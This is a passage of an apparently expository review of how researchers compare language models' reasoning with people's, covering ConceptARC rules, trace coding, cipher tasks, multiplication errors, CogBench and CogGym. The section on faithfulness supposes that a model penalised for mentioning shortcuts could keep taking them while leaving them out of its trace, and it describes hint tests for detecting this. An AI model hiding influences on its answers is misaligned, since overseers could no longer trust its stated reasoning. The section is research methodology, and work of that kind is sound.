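People can think without talking, so what they say aloud is a commentary on their thinking, and it leaves out whatever they don't notice. A model's reasoning trace is part of the process that produces its answer, because each new word depends on the text so far. The trace could therefore be a fuller record than a transcript of a person thinking aloud. But developers train reasoning models to reach correct answers, and a model can do that even if its trace doesn't accurately describe the computation inside its network. Researchers also often can't see the trace. OpenAI told users of o1, its first reasoning model, only how long the trace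 was, and some other models provide just a summary.

### Right grids and unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a model to include an explanation in its answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear.

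The team asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the new grid and the rule behind it. The models received the puzzles either as images or as text that used a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. In some conditions they could also write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study that showed people the puzzles as images. The table shows how often the grid was right.

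| | Text | Text, with code | Images | Images, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68% | 68% | 7% | 18% |
| o3, medium effort | 77% | 76% | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60% | 55% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66% | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| People | | | 73% | |

o3 did better on text with more effort and on images with code. Claude scored 60%, but would have scored 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in other layouts.

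Beger and colleagues then compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colour numbers that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the right grid, but the numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours, so the rule has nothing to do with a colour's position in the row.

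With text input, code tools and medium reasoning effort, o3 and Gemini gave the intended rule for about 72% of the grids they got right, and Claude did so for 80%. The figure for people was 91%, but it leaves out the 19% of cases where their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. It would be 74% if all of those cases were counted as failures and 93% if all were counted as successes. People probably relied on the intended concepts more often than the models did, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

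Comparing a model's accuracy with how often it gave the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct, can show whether accuracy overstates or understates its grasp of the concepts. These figures are derived from the team's breakdown and are for medium effort with code.

| | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
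| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 58% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rules, because many of their correct grids came from unintended ones. Claude also produced correct grids from unintended rules, but these were offset by puzzles where it stated the intended rule and then got the grid wrong.

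When the tasks were given as images, accuracy understated how well all three models recognised the concepts. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so they could recognise the concept and still produce the wrong grid. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Code probably helped o3 because the model could use image-processing software to read the grid.

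A few examples always fit more than one rule, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake. People might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of colours, though nobody has tested this. But a rule about colour numbers stops working when the numbers change. In a preliminary experiment, the team replaced the digits with symbols in the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an older and harder set. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The model may have relied on the numbers or found the symbols harder to read.

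A stated rule also describes only one attempt. When the team ran 48 of the test items three times each, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the items.

### Coding 192,000 traces

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models' reasoning traces. They drew on cognitive science to list 28 elements of reasoning in four groups.

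| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of sound reasoning | 4 | Keeping steps consistent, building complex ideas from simple ones |
| Monitoring and control | 5 | Judging what one knows, choosing a strategy |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | By sequence, hierarchy, cause or position in space |
| Operations | 12 | Checking a step, splitting up a problem, working backwards from the goal |

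The researchers collected 192,709 reasoning traces, which they attribute to 18 models. Sixteen of the models worked with text and one with audio. The eighteenth "model" is a collection of 18,000 traces about images, which other researchers curated and used AI models to polish, so these traces don't show how any one model reasons by itself. For comparison, 18 people recorded 54 think-aloud sessions. They could search the web as long as they said aloud what they were searching for.

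Two people scored every element in each human trace as absent, partly present or present, and the team kept the lower of the two scores. The team used these scores to refine the instructions for GPT-4.1, which marked the relevant passages in the model traces.

The main finding is that models used fewer elements on ill-structured problems, such as policy dilemmas, which have no clear goal or known method. On average, an element appeared in 34% of traces on these problems, compared with 40% on three well-structured kinds. The models mostly reasoned forward one step at a time on ill-structured problems, although using a wider range of elements was more strongly associated with success there. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that models become rigid on the problems where they most need variety.

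The large number of traces makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Ill-structured problems often have no answer key, so GPT-4o judged the answers by comparing them with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. More varied traces may have led to better answers, or only to answers that GPT-4o rated higher.

The measure of association also makes common elements look unimportant. It is the pointwise mutual information between an element *e* and success *s*, with negative values set to zero:

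PMI = log [*P*(*e* and *s*) / (*P*(*e*) *P*(*s*))]

The fraction is the success rate of traces with the element divided by the overall success rate. If an element appears in a share *p* of traces, this fraction can't exceed 1/*p*. Logical coherence appeared in 91% of traces, so its PMI could be at most about 0.09 with natural logarithms, or 0.14 with base 2. Its average PMI was 0.091. Kargupta and colleagues take this low score as a sign that models attempt coherence but do it badly. Their annotators saw models notice contradictions and fail to deal with them, which is better evidence for that claim than the score.

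The comparison between people and models used only 30 traces from each. Self-awareness, such as noticing a gap in one's knowledge, was strongly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the model traces. Abstraction was strongly present in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the model traces.

One problem was whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A participant noticed that both corners have the same colour, while every domino covers one black and one white square, so it can't be done. That transcript is 166 tokens long, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens, including a false claim that the squares along the diagonal alternate in colour. On a question about healthcare reform, however, a participant used 2,071 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 used 747.

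### Prompting models to reason differently

Correlations can't show whether an element helps, so Kargupta and colleagues also ran an intervention. For each kind of problem, they found the sequence of elements most closely associated with success and turned it into instructions for the model. They tested 15 models on about 50 problems of each kind, half of which the model had previously got right.

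The largest improvement was 66.7%, by a small model on diagnosis problems. This figure is relative, so a rise from 30% to 50% would count as 66.7%. On average, models improved by only 2%. Qwen3-14B gained 22.5% overall, while the weakest model lost more than half its accuracy. On design problems, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and the team left those results out of the averages. The conference abstract of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* gives the improvement as up to 26.7%, which matches the average gain on case analysis.

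The choice of problems could account for some of these gains. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving any given problem. If a researcher picks 25 problems it happened to solve and 25 it happened to miss, its starting score is 50%. It should score about 70% on a second attempt, a relative improvement of 40%, even without guidance. Running the same problems again with the original prompt would show how much the guidance added.

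Kargupta and colleagues conclude that the stronger models have abilities they don't use unless prompted, but acknowledge that the instructions may only help a model retrieve a familiar pattern from its training data.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Errors can reveal how a model works even when there is no trace to read. Language models are trained to predict the next word from the previous ones (autoregression), which rewards them for producing likely text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely sequence of words, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

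One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. A program that only shifted letters would do equally well on both, so GPT-4 must have been doing something else, at least in part. It may have decoded some letters and guessed the rest. People might do this too, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 differs from them.

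In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely ones.

They also compared common tasks with rare versions of them. A shift of 13 is common on the internet, while a shift of 12 is rare. Earlier models were often much worse at the rare versions, but o1 initially seemed about equally good at both. Since its scores were often close to 100%, the test might have been too easy to reveal a difference. The team therefore made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i". On this version, o1 was substantially better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

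o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first letters of words (100%) or the second letters (99.9%), but its hidden traces contained far more tokens for the second letters. Psychologists use response times similarly. If people get two kinds of question right equally often but take longer over one, that kind probably requires more work. o1 is now two years old, so we can infer little about current models from its percentages, but researchers can still compare token counts when a developer hides the trace or accuracy is close to perfect.

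### Right answers after wrong steps

When a task has a standard procedure, researchers can check a model's written steps one by one. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did this for multiplication and two other tasks. To work out 7 × 49, for instance, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 is 28, adding the 6 makes 34, and the answer is 343. They sorted each step into one of four categories:

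| Category | Example | Right value? | Right calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28 + 6 = 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Local error | 28 + 6 = 35 | No | No |
| Propagation error | 28 + 5 = 33, after carrying 5 by mistake | No | Yes |
| Restoration error | 28 + 5 = 34, after carrying 5 by mistake | Yes | No |

GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 became nearly perfect on problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training included written steps. Ananya reports that extending the training to five-digit numbers would have taken about 8.1 billion examples and cost more than $12 million.

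In the written steps, propagation errors were usually more common than local errors, so the models could mostly do single steps but couldn't link them reliably. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size for which it had seen no written steps in training, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed at least one wrong step. There may have been few correct answers, because the model did so badly on unfamiliar sizes.

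A partly correct answer isn't good evidence that a model followed the procedure either. Dziri and colleagues measured how much an easily available clue *X* reveals about a part of the answer *Y*:

Relative information gain = (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. If *Y* is the last digit of a product and *X* is the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied, no uncertainty remains and the gain is 1. For example, a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 3 always ends in 1. The models learned such patterns, which can give a model the right last digit without the rest of the multiplication.

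Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors would inevitably build up in long calculations. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability *ε*, and gets back on track after a mistake with probability *c*. After many steps, its chance of being right approaches:

*c* / (*c* + *ε*)

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and a 0.1% chance of recovering from one, its chance of being correct falls to about 9% as problems get longer. With a 9% chance of recovery, it falls only to 90%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery was rare, which was reasonable for models that never rechecked their work. Reasoning models often check and correct earlier steps, so the argument applies much less to them.

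### Whether traces reflect the computation

The main objection to studying traces is that the written steps may not have produced the answer, and right answers after wrong steps raise that possibility. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products, but there are 810,000 products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, so it seems unlikely to have seen most of them. The model may instead have worked out parts of the answer separately from the steps it wrote. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, because the team counted steps outside the standard procedure as having wrong values.

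Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues, cited in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026), set three conditions for faithfulness: the steps are sound, they helped to cause the answer, and they leave out nothing important. They found that traces often fail all three.

Even the soundness of a trace may indicate little about whether the answer is correct. Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on four benchmarks and used a program to check neighbouring sentences in the traces for contradictions. Fewer contradictions did not correlate significantly with accuracy. But this is a narrow test of soundness, because a trace can start from a false assumption and never contradict itself.

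Training could also make traces less complete. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. A reader couldn't tell from the traces alone which had happened. Traces from two models may therefore not be comparable if only one developer penalises what its model writes.

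Traces can still affect answers, since older models did much better on the Cognitive Reflection Test when they wrote out their working. But the working can help a model even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's computation.

The same doubt applies to the stated rules in ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the text answers they could assess, including those where both the rule and the grid were wrong. This shows that most of the rules were related to the answers, but not that the model used them to produce the grids. It could have found a grid in some other way and then described it.

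### Checks that remain possible

Researchers can test a stated rule without access to the trace by finding a case where it predicts a different answer from other possible rules. In the puzzle about the middle colour, the intended rule picks the colour in the middle, while Claude's stated rule picks the second smallest number. Both give 5 for the row 3, 5, 7, but for the row 3, 7, 5 the intended rule gives 7 and Claude's gives 5. If Claude picks the second smallest number on many rows like 3, 7, 5, it probably does use the rule it stated.

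If researchers can edit the trace, they can also test whether a step affects the answer. In the calculation of 7 × 49, they could change "carry 6" to "carry 5" and let the model continue. A model that uses the written step should answer 333. If it still answers 343, it either did not use the step or corrected the mistake, and the rest of the trace may show which.

To test whether traces leave out things that influenced the answer, a researcher can add a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model then chooses B far more often than it does without the note, the note must have influenced it. Among the traces where the model chose B, the share that don't mention the note estimates how often the model leaves out an influence on its answer. The researcher needs the change in answers as evidence because a trace alone can't show what it leaves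 out.

With open models, researchers can also look inside the network. Mondorf and Plank describe two such studies. One found signs that GPT-2 and LLaMA process information step by step, while the other found that LLaMA 2-7B uses several pathways at once. If the second result holds more generally, even a faithful trace would be incomplete, because a single line of text can't easily describe parallel processes.

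Sometimes it doesn't matter how the model found its answer. If a mathematician only wants to know whether a proof is correct, the proof checker Lean can check every step, even if the steps don't resemble the computation that produced them. But a psychologist who wants to know whether the model would solve a different problem in the same way still has to test it on a different problem.

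## Comparing a model's pattern of answers with people's

Psychologists have given thousands of problems to people and published the answers. Researchers can give a model the same problems and check whether the ones that are hard for people are also hard for the model, and whether it makes the same mistakes. Whether the model's answers are correct is a separate question, and some problems have no correct answer.

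In the number game, for example, participants see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge whether it is likely to produce another given number. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. When shown 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of the 11 people thought 41 was likely. The models called it likely in every run, because all the numbers are odd. People seem to have also considered how close 41 was to the others. Neither answer is a mistake, but a model that calls 41 likely would be a poor guide to how people generalise.

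### Accurate models that err differently

When a task does have correct answers, the items that somebody gets wrong are usually the most revealing. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with ten people at recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. To find out whether the models and the people missed the same silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi used Cohen's kappa (κ), the chance-corrected score that Pacchiardi and colleagues used for their word-counting classifiers. Here κ compares how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated.

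Suppose a model and a person each get 80 of 100 items right. By chance they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. With the same accuracy, κ can still vary with how many misses they share. If they miss the same 20 items, κ is 1. If they share ten misses, they agree on 80%, and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If they share none, κ is −0.25.

Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38 across the models, so a model's accuracy was a weak predictor of whether it erred where people do.

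A model can show a well-known human effect and still make different errors from people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one of them, participants see a series of letters and say whether each matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter but not the one two places earlier. Both people and models said "match" more often for lures than for other non-matching letters, so testing only for this effect would have made the models look human-like. But the models said "match" for 33% of the non-matching letters that weren't lures, compared with 7% for people.

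The same models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33% for people. They reversed only 61% of three-digit lists correctly, compared with 96% for people. The models' advantage in repeating lists is unsurprising because the digits stayed in the prompt, but that makes their trouble reversing them odder. No people took the text versions of these tasks, so some of the differences may come from the change in format.

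Researchers can also test whether a model predicts what people will do. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made on trial *i*, and *N* is the number of trials. Lower scores are better. The card-sorting test has four options, so guessing scores ln 4, or 1.386. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) used this test on seven small models, most of which return a decision without writing any text. Nox was the most accurate model at sorting the cards itself, at 32%, but it scored 1.552 at predicting people's choices, which is worse than guessing. The best predictor was Minitaur, a model trained on people's choices in experiments, which scored 1.344.

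These scores mean that the two models typically gave probabilities of 21% and 26% to the card that the person chose, so neither predicted people well. Minitaur became the most accurate sorter when Hou made every model choose its most probable option, so the ranking depends partly on how the researcher turns probabilities into choices.

### CogBench

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) was an early standard suite that scored how well models did separately from how they did it. The preprint reports seven experiments on 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, and the conference version covers 40 models. Besides performance scores, the experiments yield ten behavioural measures.

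| Experiment | Behavioural measures |
|---|---|
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | Weight given to prior odds; weight given to new evidence |
| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Two slot machines that swap payouts | Metacognition (whether confidence matches accuracy) |
| Four pairs of slot machines | Learning rate; optimism bias (learning more from good surprises than bad ones) |
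| Two-step task | Model-based planning |
| Money now or more money later | Preference for immediate rewards |
| Inflating a balloon | Risk-taking |

In the balloon task, each pump earns a point, but the balloon may burst and lose all its points. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model and its chat version performed equally badly, although one took extreme risks and the other took none. Players who never pump and players who never stop both earn nothing, so the difference between the models showed in their average number of pumps but not in their performance scores.

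Coda-Forno and colleagues scaled every measure so that a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1. A model that scores 2 is therefore as far from the average person as one that scores 0, and a higher score doesn't always mean more humanlike behaviour. GPT-4 and Claude 1 performed at human level on five of the six tasks with a performance score, but none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the behavioural measures.

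Models trained with human feedback behaved more like people than models trained without it did. Across all ten measures, their average distance from people was 11.7% smaller. On a two-dimensional map of the models, they were about twice as close to people, but that figure is less trustworthy because reducing ten dimensions to two distorts distances.

### How CogBench measures the use of evidence

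The urn experiment shows how a behavioural measure works. Urn F contains eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J contains two red and eight blue. Somebody selects an urn by spinning a wheel of fortune with six sections labelled F and four labelled J, then draws a ball from that urn. If the ball is red, what is the probability that it came from urn F?

The correct answer combines the wheel (the prior) with the ball (the evidence):

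(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

The performance score measures how close an answer is to this value. To measure how the participant used the two pieces of information, Coda-Forno and colleagues converted the probabilities to log odds and fitted this equation to the answers from many such problems:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ ln(*P*(F) / *P*(J)) + *β*₂ ln(*P*(ball | F) / *P*(ball | J))

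Here *p* is the participant's answer. The weight *β*₁ measures reliance on the wheel and *β*₂ measures reliance on the ball. A perfect reasoner has a *β*₀ of 0 and weights of 1.

Take two imaginary participants, both with a *β*₀ of 0:

| | Weight on wheel | Weight on ball | Answer after red | Answer after blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 1 | 1 | 86% | 27% |
| Participant A | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 43% |
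| Participant B | 2 | 0.2 | 75% | 63% |

A and B give the same wrong answer after a red ball, so a test with only this problem would not distinguish them. B's answer after a blue ball shows that it hardly uses the evidence, so the experiment has to vary both the wheel and the urns.

People tend to give too little weight to both the wheel and the ball. The models gave much more weight to the wheel than to the ball, although the best-known models all performed well on the task.

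### CogGym

CogBench covers learning and decision-making. CogGym, which appeared in September 2026, is much broader. Wu and colleagues collected 258 experiments from 100 papers on common-sense reasoning, including how people judge blame, infer what others know and predict how objects will move. Of these experiments, 91 use text, 82 use images and 85 use video.

The original experiments ran on many different software platforms, so the team developed a common format, the Experiment Markup Language, which lists an experiment's instructions, trials, questions and answer scales in files that a program can read. An AI agent writes a first version from the paper and the original materials. A researcher then compares it with the original experiment and sends it back for correction until the two match, which takes about an hour on average. The team also asked the original authors to review the conversions.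 The same files generate a web page for human participants and a prompt for models, so people and models get closely matched instructions and answer options.

Wu and colleagues gave the experiments to 50 models, with ten runs per trial. Their main measure is *R*², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's:

*R*² = [Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)]² / [Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)²]

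For a rating scale, *m*ᵢ is the model's average rating of item *i* and *h*ᵢ is people's average rating. For multiple choice, each option counts as a separate point, and *m*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the shares of runs and people that chose option *i*. The symbols *m̄* and *h̄* are their averages over all points. The team calculates *R*² for each experiment and averages the values.

*R*² measures how well a straight line relates the model's answers to people's, not whether the answers are equal. If people rate the blame in three stories at 20, 50 and 80, a model that answers 60, 70 and 80 gets an *R*² of 1. So does a model that answers 80, 50 and 20, because squaring removes the minus sign. Researchers who report a high *R*² should therefore also check the direction and size of the ratings.

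An average can also hide disagreement. If half of the participants answer 20 and half answer 80, a model that always answers 50 has the right average but matches no participant. The team therefore also compared whole distributions. For rating scales they used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example every answer has to move 30 points on a 100-point scale, so the distance is 0.30. For multiple choice they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

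| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, *R*² | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People, *R*² | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers, *R*² | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model, distance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| People, distance | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random answers, distance | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest *R*² in all three formats. The distances don't come from the models' own answers, because repeated runs of a model vary too little. On the same items, Claude Opus's answers varied about 10% as much as people's, and Gemini's 38%. Wu and colleagues therefore asked each model to estimate how a group of people would answer. Gemini's median distance from people on text was 0.11 with these estimates but 0.29 with its own repeated answers, which is about as far from people as random answers are. Gemini can apparently predict that people will disagree, even though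 its own answers over ten runs don't vary in the same way.

Gemini's *R*² of 0.43 on the video experiments is also less certain than it looks. The team could estimate human reliability for only 62 of the 85 experiments, and on those Gemini's *R*² was 0.23. To reach 0.43 over all 85, it would have needed an average of about 0.97 on the other 23, which is higher than people's agreement with one another. The two figures probably weren't calculated in comparable ways, and the gap between models and people on video may be even larger than it appears from the 0.43 figure.

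### How closely people agree with people

Even a second group of people wouldn't reproduce the first group's average answers exactly, so an *R*² of 1 is too strict a standard. Wu and colleagues estimated a fairer standard with split-half reliability. According to the University of Connecticut's *Reliability*, in educational testing this usually means comparing scores on the odd-numbered questions with scores on the even-numbered ones. For CogGym, the team instead divided the participants at random into two halves, correlated the halves' average answers, and repeated this 100 times.

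Each half has only half as many people, so its averages are noisier than those of the full group, and the correlation comes out too low. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the University of Florida's *Formulae for Reliability Studies* gives for tests of different lengths, corrects for this:

*r*ₗ = *Lr* / (1 + (*L* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the measured correlation and *L* is how many times larger the full sample is. With *L* = 2 and a correlation of 0.80 between the halves, the corrected value is 1.60/1.80, or 0.89. CogGym squares this to get 0.79, which can be compared with a model's *R*².

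The human figures describe groups, so they are a demanding standard for a single participant. An *R*² of 0.93 corresponds to a corrected correlation of about 0.96. If it comes from 30 people whose answers differ from a shared pattern only by random noise, setting *L* to 1/30 gives a correlation of 0.47 between two people. The expected *R*² between one person and the group's average is then 0.47 × 0.96, or about 0.45. Gemini's 0.59 on text is higher than that, so the model might not stand out among individual participants, though it is a poor substitute for the whole group.

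Low scores for models could also come from unreliable data or mistakes in converting the experiments. To check, the team had 521 new participants take 15 randomly chosen experiments on the CogGym website. Their averages matched the original ones with a mean *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. The 0.84 is a more realistic benchmark than 0.93 because the new participants came from a different sample and used the converted version. Gemini matched the original results better than the new participants did in three experiments, but in two video experiments it scored only 0.15 and 0.21, while they scored 0.82 and 0.92.

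Models might also have read the original papers. Wu and colleagues showed them the materials from 175 experiments, without titles or authors, and asked which study each came from. Gemini named the exact title 29 times and Claude Opus 4.7 five times. The similarity between a model's guess and the real title did not correlate significantly with the model's *R*² (the correlation was 0.11 for Gemini). Recognising studies is therefore unlikely to explain much of the fit, but a model could have learned from a paper's results without being able to recall its title.

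### Slow progress towards human answers

Larger models' answers usually match people's more closely on CogGym. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, *R*² on text rises from 0.08 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.49 with 35 billion. But newer models improved much more slowly on CogGym than on benchmarks of science, maths and coding. On text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.52 and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, although on images the score rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

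One can't directly compare a rise in *R*² with a rise in accuracy, because the scales differ, but the lack of progress on text between these two OpenAI models doesn't depend on that comparison. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models on maths and code by checking answers automatically, while no similar check exists for judgements of blame or of what a speaker meant.

Training on human choices doesn't easily solve the problem either. Centaur, which was trained on data from many psychology experiments, scored 0.42 on text, while the ordinary instruction-following version of its base model scored 0.48. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, raises the more basic objection that a system which predicts behaviour without proposing a mental mechanism is a model of behaviour, not of cognition. By that standard, even an *R*² of 0.93 would not explain how the model produced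 its answers.

### Are models different because they are better?

A model that makes fewer mistakes than people will differ from them on items that people get wrong. A low score for human-likeness might therefore be a sign of greater ability.

The best evidence for this comes from reading. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. At first, models that were better at predicting the next word also fit reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) shows that this relationship has reversed since about 2022, and attributes the reversal to the models' memory. For example, a model may give "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in", while many readers don't expect the word. Models also keep a perfect record of the earlier words in a text,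 some of which people forget. In line with this explanation, models with less training data or weaker access to earlier words often fit human reading times better.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that when choosing between gambles, reasoning models behave much more like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory than conversational models do. They also usually behave slightly less like people than conversational models do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also found strong performance without human-like learning.

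On other tasks, ability and human-likeness increase together. Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave people and models a task that involved gathering evidence before making a decision. Extended reasoning made the models both more accurate and more human-like in how they used the evidence. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that reasoning models generally came closer to people's judgements of games, though not for every game. *SimBench* (2025) found that larger models were better at predicting how groups of people would answer, and that models with this skill also tended to be better at knowledge-intensive reasoning.

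These results are compatible if the effect of greater capability depends on why people answer as they do. A more capable model should move away from human answers that reflect forgetting or limited knowledge and closer to those that reflect good judgement.

Wu and colleagues reject the objection for CogGym. Only 11 of its experiments reported accuracy, and most of the others involve judgements that have no correct answer. In those 11, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Across these experiments, the higher Gemini's accuracy was relative to people's, the more closely its answers tended to match theirs (a correlation of 0.72).

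This reply is weaker than it seems. Eleven experiments are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in accuracy, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93. The team also deliberately chose experiments on which people do nearly as well as possible. If people are mostly right, a model has to be right to agree with them, so a positive correlation is almost inevitable. The correlation can't show how the model's answers compare with people's on tasks where people usually make mistakes.

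Even when a question has no correct answer, it can be unclear whether a model is wrong to answer differently from people. In one experiment, Fred tells a friend that his new laptop cost $51, and participants estimate the probability of various actual prices. People gave the literal price a probability of only 19%, while Gemini gave it 100% in every run. One could say that Gemini took Fred too literally, or that people were too suspicious of him.

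A better test would separate the items most people get right from those most people get wrong. Suppose there are 70 of the first kind and 30 of the second. Model A answers all 100 correctly. Model B answers 40 of the first kind correctly and makes the usual human mistake on all 30 of the second kind. Both models agree with the majority of people on 70 items, but A disagrees only on items most people get wrong, while B disagrees only on items most people get right.

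CogGym includes at least one clear case where the models differ from people and the people are right. Participants saw an object under a cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was. Of the 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus chose it in nine.

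## Checking that a test made for people measures the same ability in a model

When someone can't tell that the object under a cloth in a picture is a bicycle, a psychologist can usually assume that the person saw its outline but couldn't work out what it was. Gemini and GPT-5.2 might instead have misread the picture. The same answer, right or wrong, can therefore have different causes in a person and a model. Some researchers conclude that nobody should give human tests to models.

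### The argument against human tests

The argument has four steps:

1. Psychologists validate a test on people. They try out the items on a sample, drop the ones that work badly, and check that the scores predict what they should.
2. The scores reflect an ability only because of certain facts about those people. Repeating digits backwards tests memory because people can't keep looking at the digits.
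3. Some of these facts are not true of models. The digits stay in the prompt, for example.
4. The same score therefore need not reflect the same ability in a model.

A vocabulary test can indicate how well adults of the same age learn because they have had about as many years to learn words. Those who know more words are probably better at learning from what they read and hear. A model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its vocabulary shows little about how well it learns. Heaven quotes Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind on the general point that psychological tests rest on assumptions that may not hold for language models.

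Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving models tests made for people to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They describe two ways such a test can go wrong. In a population mismatch, models may have the ability, but the test items relate to it differently than they do in people. In a construct mismatch, the ability may not exist in models in the form psychologists have in mind. For instance, what people call working memory might correspond to several unrelated skills in a model.

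The four steps are sound, but they show only that a score might mean something different for a model than for a person. Sühr and colleagues go further and recommend that researchers stop evaluating AI with tests made for people. That recommendation would follow only if there were no good way to find out what a model's scores mean.

### Validating a test again

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, compares giving a human test to a model with using a test in another country. A question about baseball may measure general knowledge in Chicago but knowledge of an unusual hobby in Cairo. Psychologists therefore collect new data to check whether the test measures the same ability in the new country.

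Sühr and colleagues explain how to do the check. The usual statistical model of a test item is:

*x* = *a* + *λθ* + *e*

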